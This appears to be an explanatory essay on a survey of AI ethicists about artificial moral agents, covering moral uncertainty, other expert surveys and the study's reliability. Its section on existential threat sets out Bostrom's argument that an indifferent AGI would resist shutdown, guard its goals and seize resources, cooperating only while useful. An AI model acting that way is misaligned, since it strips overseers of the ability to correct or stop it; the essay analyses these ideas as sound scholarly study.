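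Popular advice can also contain systematic errors. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which language models favoured inaction over action even more than people do. Unlike people, the models were also biased between "yes" and "no" answers, so the wording of a question could affect their advice. One of the researchers warned that people may rate a model's advice above an ethicist's even when it is no sounder. An earlier study's title gives its main finding: *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*. These findings count directly against statement 41, at least for language models, which are free of emotional turmoil in the ordinary sense but can still be irrational.

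An adviser also has an easier task than an agent. Someone who writes to a newspaper for advice has already noticed the moral problem and picked out most of the relevant facts. An agent often has to do this alone. A care robot fetching a blanket, for example, has to notice for itself that the patient has stopped eating. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) supplements the traditional vignettes with new scenarios that test moral sensitivity, and tests whether it makes a difference if a vignette identifies the relevant features in advance. *MoReBench* (2025), a set of test cases developed with 53 experts in moral philosophy, has separate scenarios for models as advisers and as agents. But even the agent scenarios are written descriptions, and a model that describes the right action may not take it while doing another task.

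We would not call an embezzler who writes an excellent column about honesty a better moral agent than a bookkeeper who writes badly and never steals. So to find out whether a machine is a better moral agent than people, researchers would have to compare what it does with what people do in the same job, over a long time and when nobody is checking.

Such a comparison could support Perspective 5's claims about conduct without refuting Perspective 4. If a care robot treated patients better than human carers for ten years, Floridi and Sanders could count it as a good moral agent, and Himma could still ask whether it understood what it was doing. A family choosing a care home would probably give more weight to the robot's record, but whether it understood would matter if it injured someone and the family wanted to know whom to blame.

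## Which ethicists see machines as an existential threat, and what do they propose?

The scholars in Perspective 3 agree as strongly as the grid allows that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could threaten human existence just by being indifferent to human values. They do not conclude that nobody should build moral machines. They want machines that hold human values and are unsure which moral theory is correct. Five statements show this view most clearly:

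| Statement (shortened) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44. Mere indifference to human values could be enough for AGIs to pose an existential threat. | −1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 18. Machines should be fundamentally uncertain about morality. | −5 | 1 | 4 | −2 | −4 |
| 15. Ethical design should go beyond prohibiting unethical behaviour. | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 10. Safety features, codes of conduct, certification and limits on where machines operate are enough to ensure that they will not hurt people. | −4 | −2 | −5 | −4 | −3 |
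| 7. Developing AMAs prevents machines from hurting people. | −1 | −3 | −4 | −2 | 4 |

The group's scores on statements 15 and 10 show that it has little faith in restrictions. In the comments that Martinho and colleagues published, one scholar in the group accepted that safety features and certification are necessary, but warned that relying on them alone would avoid small problems while "walking humanity into huge problems". This fits the worry about indifference, because a list of forbidden acts covers only the harms somebody foresaw, and a machine that doesn't care about people has no reason to avoid the others.

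The group doesn't trust moral machines to be harmless either, and it rejects statement 7 more firmly than any other group. One member joked that such machines might conclude that humans need to be eliminated, and added that a machine that can take moral positions isn't necessarily friendly. So whether such a machine is safe depends a lot on which morals it has and how confidently it holds them.

Both sceptical perspectives share Perspective 3's worry about indifference. They deny that computers can be moral agents, but the threat requires only capability and indifference, and a machine that cannot understand morality could hardly care about it. One scholar in Perspective 4 imagined a rubbish-sweeping machine that decides the best way to eliminate rubbish is to kill everyone. The machine objectivists of Perspective 5 are neutral. Perspective 1 slightly disagrees, though its score is probably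 a little too low, because one member mistakenly put the statement at the wrong end of the grid. Perspective 3's remedy is more distinctive than its fear, since no other perspective scores statement 18 above +1.

### The argument from indifference

Statement 44 comes word for word from Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a review of proposals for preventing such a catastrophe. The full argument combines their account of how machines could become powerful with two theses that Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends. Roughly, it goes as follows:

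1. AGIs will become very powerful.
2. An AGI can be highly intelligent whatever its final goal is.
3. For almost any final goal, it helps to keep running, to keep the goal and to acquire resources.
4. People use the same resources and might try to switch the AGI off.
5. So a powerful AGI that does not care about people could destroy them, even if it has nothing against them.

Sotala and Yampolskiy describe two ways the first step could happen. Firms may gradually replace workers with machines because machines are cheaper, until people have handed over so many decisions that they can no longer easily take them back. Or AGIs may suddenly multiply or improve, for example by designing better versions of themselves. The gradual version is easier to believe because it requires only ordinary commercial motives.

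Bostrom calls the second step the orthogonality thesis. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal as one that the agent pursues for its own sake. A highly intelligent agent could have the final goal of curing diseases or of counting the grains of sand on a beach, and becoming more intelligent would not by itself make an agent that counts sand care about diseases.

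The third step is the instrumental convergence thesis. Suppose an AGI's only goal is to calculate as many decimals of pi as possible. It will calculate more of them if nobody switches it off, nobody gives it a different goal, and it has more computers. A modest goal does not necessarily avoid the problem. Bostrom points out that an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check again and again that it really has made 32, as long as checking doesn't set back any of its other goals.

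The pi machine is not hostile to people, but they use energy and matter that it could turn into computers. It might cooperate with them for years because doing so produces more decimals, then stop when cooperating no longer helps. A record of good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the machine is safe.

Designers' good intentions may not be enough. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of a machine that maximises the satisfaction of people's preferences by altering their brains so that they want things that are easy to provide. The machine satisfies people's desires without regard for whether those desires are really their own.

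### Objections

Bostrom argues that intelligence would not necessarily stop a machine from killing people. Beliefs alone may not motivate anyone, as David Hume thought, so a machine could know that killing is wrong and not care. Even if full understanding of morality always motivates, a machine could be excellent at planning without that understanding. Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he can still be very good at getting what he wants.

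This reply succeeds partly because Bostrom defines intelligence so narrowly. It does not settle whether the methods that make machines capable also tend to give them some moral understanding. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible, but this does not show that they are likely. Bostrom thought it would probably be technically easier to build an AGI with a simple goal than one with human values. That is less obvious now that the most capable systems learn from human writing and pick up much of what people say about right and wrong, although a system can describe human values accurately without acting on them.

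Others doubt that machines could gain so much power. Mario Verdicchio and Deborah Johnson object that the disaster scenarios leave out the people who would have to take part in them. They think these scenarios give a future superintelligence almost magical powers to act without human cooperation, according to Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge in *Editor's Introduction*. This is a reasonable objection to stories of sudden takeover, but a weaker one to the gradual version, in which people cooperate at every stage because they benefit from it.

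A scholar in Perspective 4 did not see AGI as a viable project. This view is compatible with statement 44, which is only that an indifferent AGI could be a threat. The statement includes no probability, whereas AI experts are asked to estimate one in surveys.

The third step is perhaps the most doubtful. People do not guard their final goals very closely, and Bostrom suggests this may often be because they do not know precisely what those goals are. If so, a machine that was unsure of its goals might also be more willing to let people correct it, which is one reason to take Perspective 3's remedy seriously.

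### How a machine could be unsure about morality

Statement 18 closely matches a proposal that Kyle Bogosian published in 2017. He thought that projects to build AMAs had not dealt with the widespread disagreement among moral philosophers, and that engineers should respond by making machines fundamentally uncertain about morality. Boddington and colleagues, who edited the journal issue that included his paper, explain that he adopts a voting procedure from the philosopher William MacAskill. The machine has a credence in each of several moral theories, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the theory is to be correct. Theories with higher credence have more influence on what the machine does.

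*Making decisions when both morally and empirically uncertain*, a post based on MacAskill's 2014 thesis, describes three ways to combine the theories, depending on how they evaluate acts. If the theories measure how good each act is on a common scale, the machine can average their values, weighted by its credence in each theory. If each theory has its own scale, the machine adjusts the scales so that the values on each are equally spread out before averaging. If the theories only rank the acts, it can use the Borda rule, which gives an act points for every alternative ranked below it.

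Suppose a care robot could hide medicine in the food of a patient who has refused it. It has a credence of 0.7 in a theory that puts health first, on which hiding the medicine is worth +1. It has a credence of 0.3 in a theory on which deceiving the patient is a serious wrong, worth −10. Leaving her alone is worth 0 on both. With a common scale, the expected value of hiding the medicine is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = −2.3.

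This is less than 0, so the robot leaves her alone. A robot that was certain of the health theory would hide the medicine. So would a robot with the same doubts that followed only the theory it found most likely, a rule that *Making decisions under moral uncertainty* calls "My Favourite Theory". In this example, a robot that weighs both theories has to be more than 91% confident in the health theory before it will deceive her.

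A scholar in Perspective 3 argued that, because people disagree so much about morality, an AGI committed to the wrong principles could behave arbitrarily badly. If the AGI also gives some weight to theories that condemn a catastrophe, it may avoid causing one even when the theory it gives the most weight recommends doing so.

A scholar in Perspective 2 thought that uncertainty would also give a machine an incentive to interact with people to understand their moral preferences better. *Moral uncertainty*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, adds the condition that some conceivable observation must be able to resolve the uncertainty. The robot can ask the patient what she wants, but her answer will not tell it whether health matters more than honesty.

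Uncertainty makes a machine safer only if human values are among the possibilities it considers. The pi machine would be no safer if it were unsure whether to calculate pi or the square root of 2. So Perspective 3's remedy needs both moral uncertainty and human values. Martinho and colleagues write in their summary of the perspective that machines without these pose an existential threat. But the claim that uncertainty would reduce the threat appears in none of the 45 statements, so it is largely the researchers' interpretation, with some support from the comments.

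### Comparing theories

The robot's calculation assumes that +1 on one theory and −10 on the other are in the same units. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, explains why even similar theories are hard to put in the same units. Total utilitarianism aims for the greatest sum of happiness and average utilitarianism for the highest average. Creating a happy person who is less happy than everyone else raises the sum and lowers the average, and there is no obvious way to convert between the two.

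The choice of method can reverse the robot's decision. If we rescale the two theories so that the gap between the two acts is the same on both, the health theory outweighs the other by 0.7 to 0.3, and the robot hides the medicine. The Borda rule gives the same result. So a machine that uses MacAskill's method is not always cautious, because its caution in the first calculation came from the size of the −10.

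Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, objects that the Borda rule implicitly turns rankings into measurements of how much better one act is than another. The result can also depend on how many alternatives we list. Suppose the robot can leave the patient alone in three ways, by telling a nurse, leaving a note or doing nothing, and both theories prefer them in that order. Hiding the medicine beats all three on the health theory and none on the other theory, so it scores 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. Telling a nurse beats two alternatives on the health theory and three on the other, so it scores 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.3. The robot now tells a nurse, although hiding the medicine would have won by 0.7 to 0.3 if these were the only two options.

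A common scale avoids this problem but lets extreme theories dominate. If the robot has a credence of 0.001 in a theory that assigns hiding the medicine a value of −1,000,000, that theory contributes −1,000 to the expected value and outweighs everything else. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) discusses it at length. It is especially serious for Perspective 3, because an extreme theory could recommend a catastrophe. For example, a machine might give a tiny credence to the view that ending all suffering would justify anything, including everyone's death.

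Bostrom's own suggestion is a moral parliament, in which each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence and the delegates bargain over what to do. Delegates who oppose deceiving the patient could give way on matters they care less about in return for votes on this one. A theory with a credence of 0.001 would have too few delegates to dictate anything. AI Safety Book's *Moral Uncertainty* suggests that AI systems could simulate such a parliament. This is attractive, but engineers would still have to choose the bargaining rules, which could affect the decisions.

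Boddington and colleagues doubt this approach because it seems to assume that one moral theory is correct and that each candidate has some probability of being it, which many moral theorists would dispute. They also think it suits consequentialists better than people who think some acts are absolutely forbidden. People who disagree about the theories will probably also disagree about the credences, so somebody has to decide that the health theory gets 0.7. Bogosian accepts that there will be errors but sees no alternative. The editors reply that a person could always be kept involved in the decision. That may work for a care robot with a nurse nearby, but Sotala and Yampolskiy expect people to have fewer chances to intervene in time as machines become more autonomous.

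### Does uncertainty invite trouble?

Statement 18 has the lowest possible score in Perspective 1. One scholar in the group wrote that it "just seems like asking for trouble", and others insisted that autonomous machines must be able to judge moral questions. Some of them seem to have taken uncertainty to mean having no morals, which is not what Bogosian proposes.

A machine that is uncertain between several theories does not always prefer to do nothing. Suppose the patient will probably die without the medicine, so leaving her alone is worth −20 on the health theory. The expected value of leaving her alone is then 0.7 × (−20) = −14, which is worse than the −2.3 for hiding the medicine, so the robot hides it.

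A more serious worry is that people could exploit the machine's openness. Someone who wanted help with a crime could try to persuade it to give more credence to an unusual moral theory. Perspective 1 is probably right that a machine should not be open to persuasion about everything. Designers could add a few fixed prohibitions and leave the machine unsure about the rest. Proponents of Perspective 3 could accept this, since they object only to relying on prohibitions alone.

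### From moral theories to language models

Three of the four researchers who ran the survey have built a model of moral uncertainty themselves. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus, 2021) uses a statistical model of people's choices to divide society into a few classes with different moral preferences, which together represent a machine's uncertainty. In the paper's example, described on TU Delft's website, AI systems make decisions about transport policy. The researchers highlight cases in which a morally uncertain system and a morally certain one choose different policies.

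This shows that uncertainty can affect what a machine decides, but not that the machine makes better decisions. It also uses the number of people who hold a moral view in place of the probability that the view is correct. Ethicists with sceptical perspectives would object that this derives an ought from an is.

Recent research suggests that language models do not yet reflect moral disagreement well. The mismatch that *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found is largest on divisive dilemmas, where one would most want a model to be unsure. *MoReBench* (2025) tested whether models can reason within five ethical frameworks and found that they favour some, such as utilitarianism and Kant's ethics. A vote among theories would hardly be fair if the model conducting it reasons better for some theories than for others.

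Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude comes close to statement 18. It asks the model to hold calibrated uncertainty across ethical views instead of adopting one fixed framework, alongside a few absolute prohibitions. But unlike Bogosian's proposed machine, Claude has no list of credences that an inspector could read. A model can write that it is unsure and then act as if it were certain, so its uncertainty has to show in its actions, such as whether it asks the patient before touching her food.

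## What do other surveys of philosophers and AI experts show?

Most other surveys in this area are ordinary questionnaires, in which people answer one question at a time. Unlike a Q study, they can estimate how common an opinion is, provided that the people who reply resemble those who don't. The larger ones included questions related to artificial morality, such as whether a machine could be conscious, whether it would be dangerous and whether people could wrong it, but none on whether anyone should build moral machines.

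### What philosophers think about minds and moral principles

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, surveyed philosophers in October and November 2020, while Martinho and colleagues were still collecting their rankings. It invited 7,685 people: regular members of philosophy departments in six English-speaking countries, and philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. Of these, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. Everyone got 40 main questions and at least ten of 60 additional ones. The percentages in PhilPapers' *Survey Results* combine those who accept an answer with those who lean toward it. Seven of the questions bear on artificial morality:

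| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Are some current AI systems conscious? | Yes 3%, no 82% |
| Are some future AI systems conscious? | Yes 39%, no 27% |
| Does the Chinese room understand? | Yes 18%, no 67% |
| Free will | Compatibilism 59%, libertarianism 19%, no free will 11% |
| Moral principles | Generalism 55%, particularism 34% |
| Normative ethics | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
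| Meta-ethics | Moral realism 62%, anti-realism 26% |

The two AI items were part of a longer question, answered by about 1,090 philosophers, about which kinds of beings have some conscious members. For future AI systems, 39% said yes, a third gave neither a yes nor a no, and the rest said no. About as many said yes for flies (35%). Fewer said yes for current AI systems, meaning those of 2020, than for plants (7%).

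Many of those who answered this question had volunteered for extra questions, which could have distorted the result. The organisers therefore looked separately at people whose compulsory set included it, and corrected for gender and specialism. If we also count people who skipped the question, these adjustments lower the share for future AI systems only from 37% to 35%.

Philosophers who expect conscious machines may not expect them to be moral agents, since they may have something like a fly in mind. But if a moral agent must be conscious, as Himma holds, then the 27% who say no future AI system is conscious have also ruled out machine moral agents.

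In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following written rules, so well that people outside think he speaks Chinese. Two thirds of philosophers say there is no understanding in this case. This is close to the claim in Perspective 4 that computers lack conceptual understanding, which the other four perspectives reject, so philosophers at large may be more sympathetic to Perspective 4 than most of the AI ethicists were. However, the example suggests at most that following a program is not enough for understanding. Someone could accept this and still think a robot with senses and a body would understand some of what it says.

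The answers on moral principles bear on statement 14, that ethics cannot be reduced to an algorithm, which divided the two camps most sharply in the 2020 data. Particularists think the rightness of an act depends on the details of the case in a way that no general principle captures. If they are right, nobody could write a complete set of principles for a top-down machine, though a machine might still learn from cases. But many generalists could also agree with statement 14, since a principle such as "Treat people with respect" may be true but would still be very hard to program. So some philosophers outside the 34% who are particularists would probably also side with the sceptics.

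Philosophers in general would give engineers no clearer answer about which moral theory to program than the AI ethicists would. None of the three main theories attracts a majority, and some people chose more than one. At least one robot builder considered consequentialism the easiest to implement, but it comes last by a small margin, or second among people who endorsed only one theory.

Disagreement of this kind led Bogosian to propose morally uncertain machines. Boddington and colleagues objected that such a machine seems to assume that one of the theories is correct. Most philosophers are moral realists, who think, roughly, that there are moral facts, but they can think this without believing that any of the familiar theories is correct.

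### Were the ethicists unusual about free will?

Martinho and colleagues suspected that the broad rejection of statement 34, which makes free will a condition of moral agency, reflected their participants' background. If so, we would expect philosophers in general to be much more sympathetic to radical free will.

Only 19% of the philosophers surveyed accept or lean toward libertarianism, the view that people have radical free will. Even if everyone who chose "other" were a libertarian, the total would be 30%. Compatibilism has three times as many supporters as libertarianism, and it gained some ground between 2009 and 2020 in the departments that PhilPapers could compare. So the scholars who argued that people lack radical free will but are still moral agents made a claim that most philosophers would find quite ordinary.

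Compatibilists hold that a choice can be free even if prior causes determine it, though they may also believe that some human choices have no determining cause. They can therefore reject the argument that a program cannot be free because its code and inputs determine what it does.

Some scholars went further and dismissed free will of any kind. The researchers may be right here. Nearly four fifths of philosophers think people have free will in some sense, and many care about it because they think responsibility depends on it. A compatibilist could well accept the statement for the programs of 2020, on the grounds that they lacked even ordinary freedom. But the PhilPapers survey had no question about whether moral agency requires free will, so we can't tell from its figures how unusual these scholars were.

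The comparison also relies on philosophers in general having views similar to those of traditional ethicists. Specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were about 1.5 times as common among the respondents as among the people invited, and specialists in ethics and political philosophy were slightly underrepresented. Correcting for this and for gender changes each of the free-will figures by less than a percentage point, which is too little to make the suspicion about radical free will plausible.

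### Do philosophers fall into groups?

The PhilPapers organisers also looked for patterns across topics, but they correlated answers, whereas Q-methodology correlates people. They scored each respondent's attitude to a view from −2 (reject) to +2 (accept), then calculated for every pair of views how far people who accept one also tend to accept the other.

To find clusters, they treated two views as close if the correlation between them was strong, whether positive or negative. Theism and physicalism about the mind could therefore be grouped together even if hardly anyone holds both, because knowing someone's answer to one would help to predict the other. This is a reasonable way to find related topics, but one person may not hold all the views in a cluster.

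They found some small clusters and no large ones. In a principal component analysis of 101 answers, the first component accounts for 12% of the variation and seems to combine moral realism with rationalism. The second accounts for 9% and might be a science-friendly outlook. Theism and physicalism were the single answers that best predicted the others, but each explained only 3.5% of the variation in the rest. Even the ten most useful answers together explained less than 12%.

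So even if we know what a philosopher thinks about God, free will and moral facts, we know rather little about their other opinions. The five perspectives together account for 57% of the variation in the ethicists' rankings, but this higher percentage doesn't show that they are more coherent. The two percentages are not comparable, because the ethicists ranked 45 statements on a single subject, several of which make nearly the same point, whereas the philosophers answered questions about everything from vagueness to quantum mechanics. The philosophy survey's organisers also warn that their clusters depend heavily on which questions they asked.

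### AI experts on catastrophe

An older survey, which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, included some philosophers of AI. One of its four groups of experts was made up of people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and about half of the 88 attendees replied. Müller and Bostrom asked participants to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100% between five long-run outcomes for humanity. On average, the conference group gave about 40% to good or extremely good outcomes and about 35% to bad or extremely bad ones. Roughly half of that 35% was for an existential catastrophe. These averages come from a few dozen people who answered before modern language models existed, and they don't show whether anyone in the group thought that giving machines morals would help.

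*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is closer in aim to the ethicist survey, because Field wanted to know which beliefs lie behind the disagreement. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 took part (about 10%). Two thirds were academics, and about ten were AI safety researchers, most of whom he found through the fellowship that funded his work. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Field had taken the statements from objections raised in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts, using the language model Claude to extract them.

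He found two viewpoints. On the "controllable tool" view, future AIs will be tools without goals of their own (37% agreed), catastrophic risks are generally overstated (43%), and people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly (35%). On the "uncontrollable agent" view, drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs (51%), and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77%).

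These viewpoints are groups of statements whose answers correlate, not groups of people, and many respondents do not fit neatly into either. Since 77% think researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% think such risks are overstated, at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both. These answers are consistent, because someone can think that a danger deserves attention and that newspapers exaggerate it. The two viewpoints could also be the ends of a single scale of worry, and it would be difficult to find much more structure with only nine statements.

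One of the nine statements is that some AIs, now or in the future, may be moral patients with a welfare that we should care about. Among respondents, 57% agreed and 21% disagreed. The claim is cautious, since agreeing only requires thinking this is possible. Agreement barely correlated with the other beliefs, so people who see AI as a tool and people who see it as a dangerous agent were about equally likely to agree.

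Field also writes that support for this statement was similar across professions, but his averages don't quite support this. Safety researchers averaged 4.3 out of 5, academics 3.3 and industry professionals 3.2. The difference is large, though it may not mean much with about ten safety researchers in the sample.

Field suspects that scepticism about AI risk comes less from rejecting the arguments than from not knowing them. Of his participants, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, on which the argument from indifference relies. Those who knew it well were less likely to think that future AIs will be mere tools (29%, compared with 41% of the others). But people who worry about AI also have more reason to read about its dangers, so their worry may have come before their knowledge. Field also had participants read a short text, in most cases a warning about AI or other technology,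 and their opinions hardly changed. This counts somewhat against his explanation, although people may not learn much from a short text.

How worried AI researchers seem also depends on the question. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked researchers to write down their greatest worry about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, and it was not among the ten most common concerns. This is compatible with Field's 77%, because people can think a risk is worth preventing without naming it as their greatest worry. It is also compatible with Perspective 3, whose members ranked a statement about existential risk at the top of a list that other people had written.

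### Conscious machines and what we could expect of them

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad asked 67 people for forecasts about digital minds (*Futures with Digital Minds*, 2025). The group included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 people in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked participants to consider only those that could fare well or badly to at least roughly the same degree as a typical human.

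The median participant gave a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle, and a 50% probability that someone will have created one by 2050. Only 12% thought it more likely than not that nobody would ever create one. Philosophers in the PhilPapers survey were much less confident, and 39% said that some future AI systems are conscious. The five years between the surveys may explain part of the difference, but recruitment probably explains more. Caviola and Saad looked for people who had thought about digital minds, and warn that their sample probably overrepresents those who consider the subject important.

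The questions were mainly about machines as moral patients. Participants disagreed about whether the lives of digital minds would be good or bad on balance, and about whether protecting their welfare would help or hinder AI safety. If a system has experiences, monitoring it or shutting it down could harm it. This is a problem for Perspective 2, because the checks that make a machine predictable and accountable could also wrong it. It is less of a problem for someone in Perspective 4 who thinks machines will have no experiences.

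In May 2024, a larger survey asked 582 AI researchers and a nationally representative sample of 825 American adults what they would expect of such a machine as an agent (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*). The researchers had all published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal in 2022, and 6.2% of those who received the invitation took part. The email did not reveal the topic, which should have reduced the chance that mainly enthusiasts replied.

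Half of each sample estimated the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by certain dates:

| Median estimate | 2024 | 2034 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 1% | 25% | 70% |
| US public | 5% | 30% | 60% |

Answers varied widely around the medians. About a quarter of the AI researchers thought there was at least a 10% chance that such a system already existed, and the mean estimate for 2024 was 12%. For 2100, the middle half of their answers ranged from 30% to 95%.

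Participants then considered an AI system they were confident had subjective experience. Strong majorities in both groups agreed that it should be held accountable for its actions, treat others well, and behave honestly and fairly. Both groups were least willing to give it autonomy or civil and political rights, such as the vote.

This is the closest any of the large surveys comes to asking whether machines can be moral agents, but it does not show which theory is right. Himma would expect people to hold a conscious machine accountable. Floridi and Sanders would also hold an unconscious machine accountable, but participants were not asked about that case.

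The answers about particular jobs are better evidence of what people think morality requires. Most of the public thought that an AI system would need subjective experience to perform as well as a skilled human judge or therapist. There was no job or task on the list that a majority of the AI researchers thought required it. The public's view therefore seems a little closer to Perspective 4, at least about work that calls for moral judgement or sympathy, while the AI researchers think that an AI system can perform well without subjective experience.

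Dreksler and colleagues also asked whether AI systems with subjective experience would behave more morally toward humanity than those without it. Neither the researchers nor the public reached a consensus. The question is a version of the dispute between Perspectives 4 and 5 over whether feelings make an agent better or worse. Respondents were more willing to see such systems as dangerous, and 59% of the public and 46% of the researchers thought they would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI systems.

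The public and the researchers differed most over what to do. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build AI systems with subjective experience, while 17% of the researchers agreed and 59% disagreed. This resembles the dispute over whether to build moral machines, but people's reasons may be quite different. Someone might oppose conscious machines because they could suffer, but welcome unconscious ones that reason about ethics.

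The *AI Consciousness & Moral Status Survey (AI CoMS)*, an expert survey inspired by PhilPapers, began in 2024. It included direct questions about the moral agency of AI systems, and its other topics included suffering and existential risk (sableye, 2024, *AI consciousness & moral status*). Its page still has a call for participants and no results, so the organisers appear never to have published any. Nobody seems to have published a survey of philosophers about AI in 2026 either. Dreksler and colleagues name philosophers of mind among the groups that researchers should survey next.

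### Doctors and judges

The surveys closest in method to the ethicist survey come from members of the same team. For *A Healthy Debate* (2021), Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus ran a Q study of medical doctors in the Netherlands, Portugal and the United States and found four perspectives on the ethics of AI in healthcare. One is that AI is a helpful tool that leaves doctors more time for what they trained to do. Two others differ on whether private technology companies can be trusted to behave ethically or need strict regulation. The main concern in the fourth is that doctors must be able to understand the tools they use.

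The doctors disagreed about companies, rules and explanations, which are the concerns of Perspective 2. None of their perspectives is about whether a machine could be a moral agent. This fits the idea that people think about ethics differently when they have a particular workplace in mind. But the researchers also chose different statements for the doctors to rank, and the doctors were unlikely to form a perspective on free will if no statement mentioned it.

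Martinho later surveyed judges about what AI would mean for their profession, legal principles and how cases are decided. That survey also covered a particular kind of work rather than machine morality in general.

### Do the same dividing lines recur?

| Survey | Who answered | Result nearest to artificial morality | Main division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martinho and colleagues, 2020 | 50 AI ethics scholars (18% of those invited) | Five perspectives on AMAs | Whether an algorithm can capture ethics |
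| PhilPapers, 2020 | 1,785 philosophers (23%) | 39% say some future AI systems are conscious | Many small divisions and no large clusters |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Conference attendees, one of four groups (about half) | Long-run outcomes about 40% good, 35% bad | Good or bad outcomes |
| Field, 2025 | 111 AI experts (about 10%) | 57% say some AIs may be moral patients | Controllable tool or uncontrollable agent |
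| Caviola and Saad, 2025 | 67 invited experts | Median 90% that digital minds are possible | Whether their welfare will be good or bad |
| Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 | 582 AI researchers (6.2%) and 825 US adults | Strong majorities would hold a conscious AI accountable | Whether to build such systems |
| Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus, 2021 | Medical doctors in three countries | Four perspectives on AI in healthcare | Whether to trust companies or regulate them |

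The clearest recurring disagreement is over whether advanced AI is a tool or something more. It appears in Field's two viewpoints and is close to the old dispute between discontinuity and continuity views. The AI ethicists disagreed about it less than the AI experts did. All five perspectives among the ethicists include the view that some artificial systems may have too much agency to count as simple tools, whereas 37% of Field's experts think future AIs will be tools without goals of their own. The sceptics among the ethicists deny that machines have morality, but this is compatible with machines having goals.

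Several groups are also divided over whether to rely on outside checks, including the doctors and, to some extent, the AI researchers. The researchers were evenly split on whether governments should now regulate AI systems with subjective experience (41% for, 40% against). This split is only loosely similar to the dispute between Perspectives 1 and 2, because a supporter of regulation could want the regulator to insist on moral reasoning.

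Two of the perspectives have no obvious counterpart in other surveys. No other survey included a question about machines that are uncertain between moral theories, the approach recommended in Perspective 3. The only question related to Perspective 5, about which AI systems would behave more morally, had inconclusive results. The other surveys also didn't include a question about whether an algorithm can capture ethics. PhilPapers could add this as a yes-or-no question to its next survey, which would at least show how many philosophers hold each view.

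## How far can the five groups be trusted?

The data support some of the five groups much better than others. Other surveys barely cover the views behind Perspectives 3 and 5, so the evidence for those two groups comes almost entirely from the 50 rankings of 2020. Perspectives 1, 2 and 4 have somewhat more outside support, but their details come from the same rankings.

### Who answered

Martinho and colleagues counted anyone with at least one publication in AI ethics as an ethicist, so a computer scientist who had co-authored a single paper qualified, as did a philosopher who had worked on ethics for decades. They accept that they did not define this population rigorously and that it mixes machine ethicists, robot ethicists and ethicists of technology. They thought these groups would be very hard to separate because the same scholars write on overlapping topics. The article gives no breakdown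 by discipline, so readers cannot tell whether, for example, engineers lean towards Perspective 1.

The researchers found many of the scholars through articles on AMAs. Someone who thinks the idea is silly is less likely to have written about it or to spend 20 minutes ranking statements about it. This may have reduced the number of sceptics, but it didn't exclude them, since 18 of the 42 defining sorts belong to Perspectives 2 and 4.

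The main defence is that a Q study needs a variety of views, not a representative sample, because a group's size hardly affects the ranking that represents it. Martinho and colleagues add that it does little harm if people with strong opinions are keener to take part, as long as enough neutral people do too.

This defends the rankings well, but it gives weaker support to the claim that the list of perspectives is complete. With an 18% response rate, 227 invitations produced no ranking, and nobody knows whether a sixth view was common among those scholars. The researchers concede that some of these scholars may have had strong opinions but failed to finish for technical or personal reasons. They also call their sample representative of scholars who publish on AI ethics. Their method doesn't require a representative sample, and the response rate gives little support for the claim that they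 had one.

Eight people completed the survey without defining any perspective. The supplement prints comments only from people who belong to a group, so it does not show what these eight thought.

### Is there really a fifth group?

The researchers' rule for choosing the number of factors required at least three defining sorts for each, and Perspective 5 has exactly three. If one of those three scholars had not taken part, the rule would probably have led to a different number of groups.

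The conventional reliability of Perspective 5 is 0.92, compared with 0.98 for Perspective 1, which has thirteen defining sorts. As a result, the standard error of each score is about 0.8 places on the grid for Perspective 5 and 0.4 for Perspective 1. A difference between the two perspectives has to be about 1.7 places to be significant at the 5% level. The statements that set Perspective 5 apart are well above this threshold. For instance, the claim that machines will be better moral agents than people is five places higher in Perspective 5 than in Perspective 1.

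However, as Zabala and Pascual point out, the standard error depends mainly on the number of defining sorts, so it doesn't show how closely the three scholars agree. The loadings would help to show this, but the article and its supplement do not give them.

Zabala and Pascual also describe how Fairweather re-analysed three Q studies using only some of the participants each time. The interpretation could change greatly when a study had more than two factors, or when few participants closely matched a factor. The ethicist survey has five factors, and Perspective 5 has the fewest closely matching participants.

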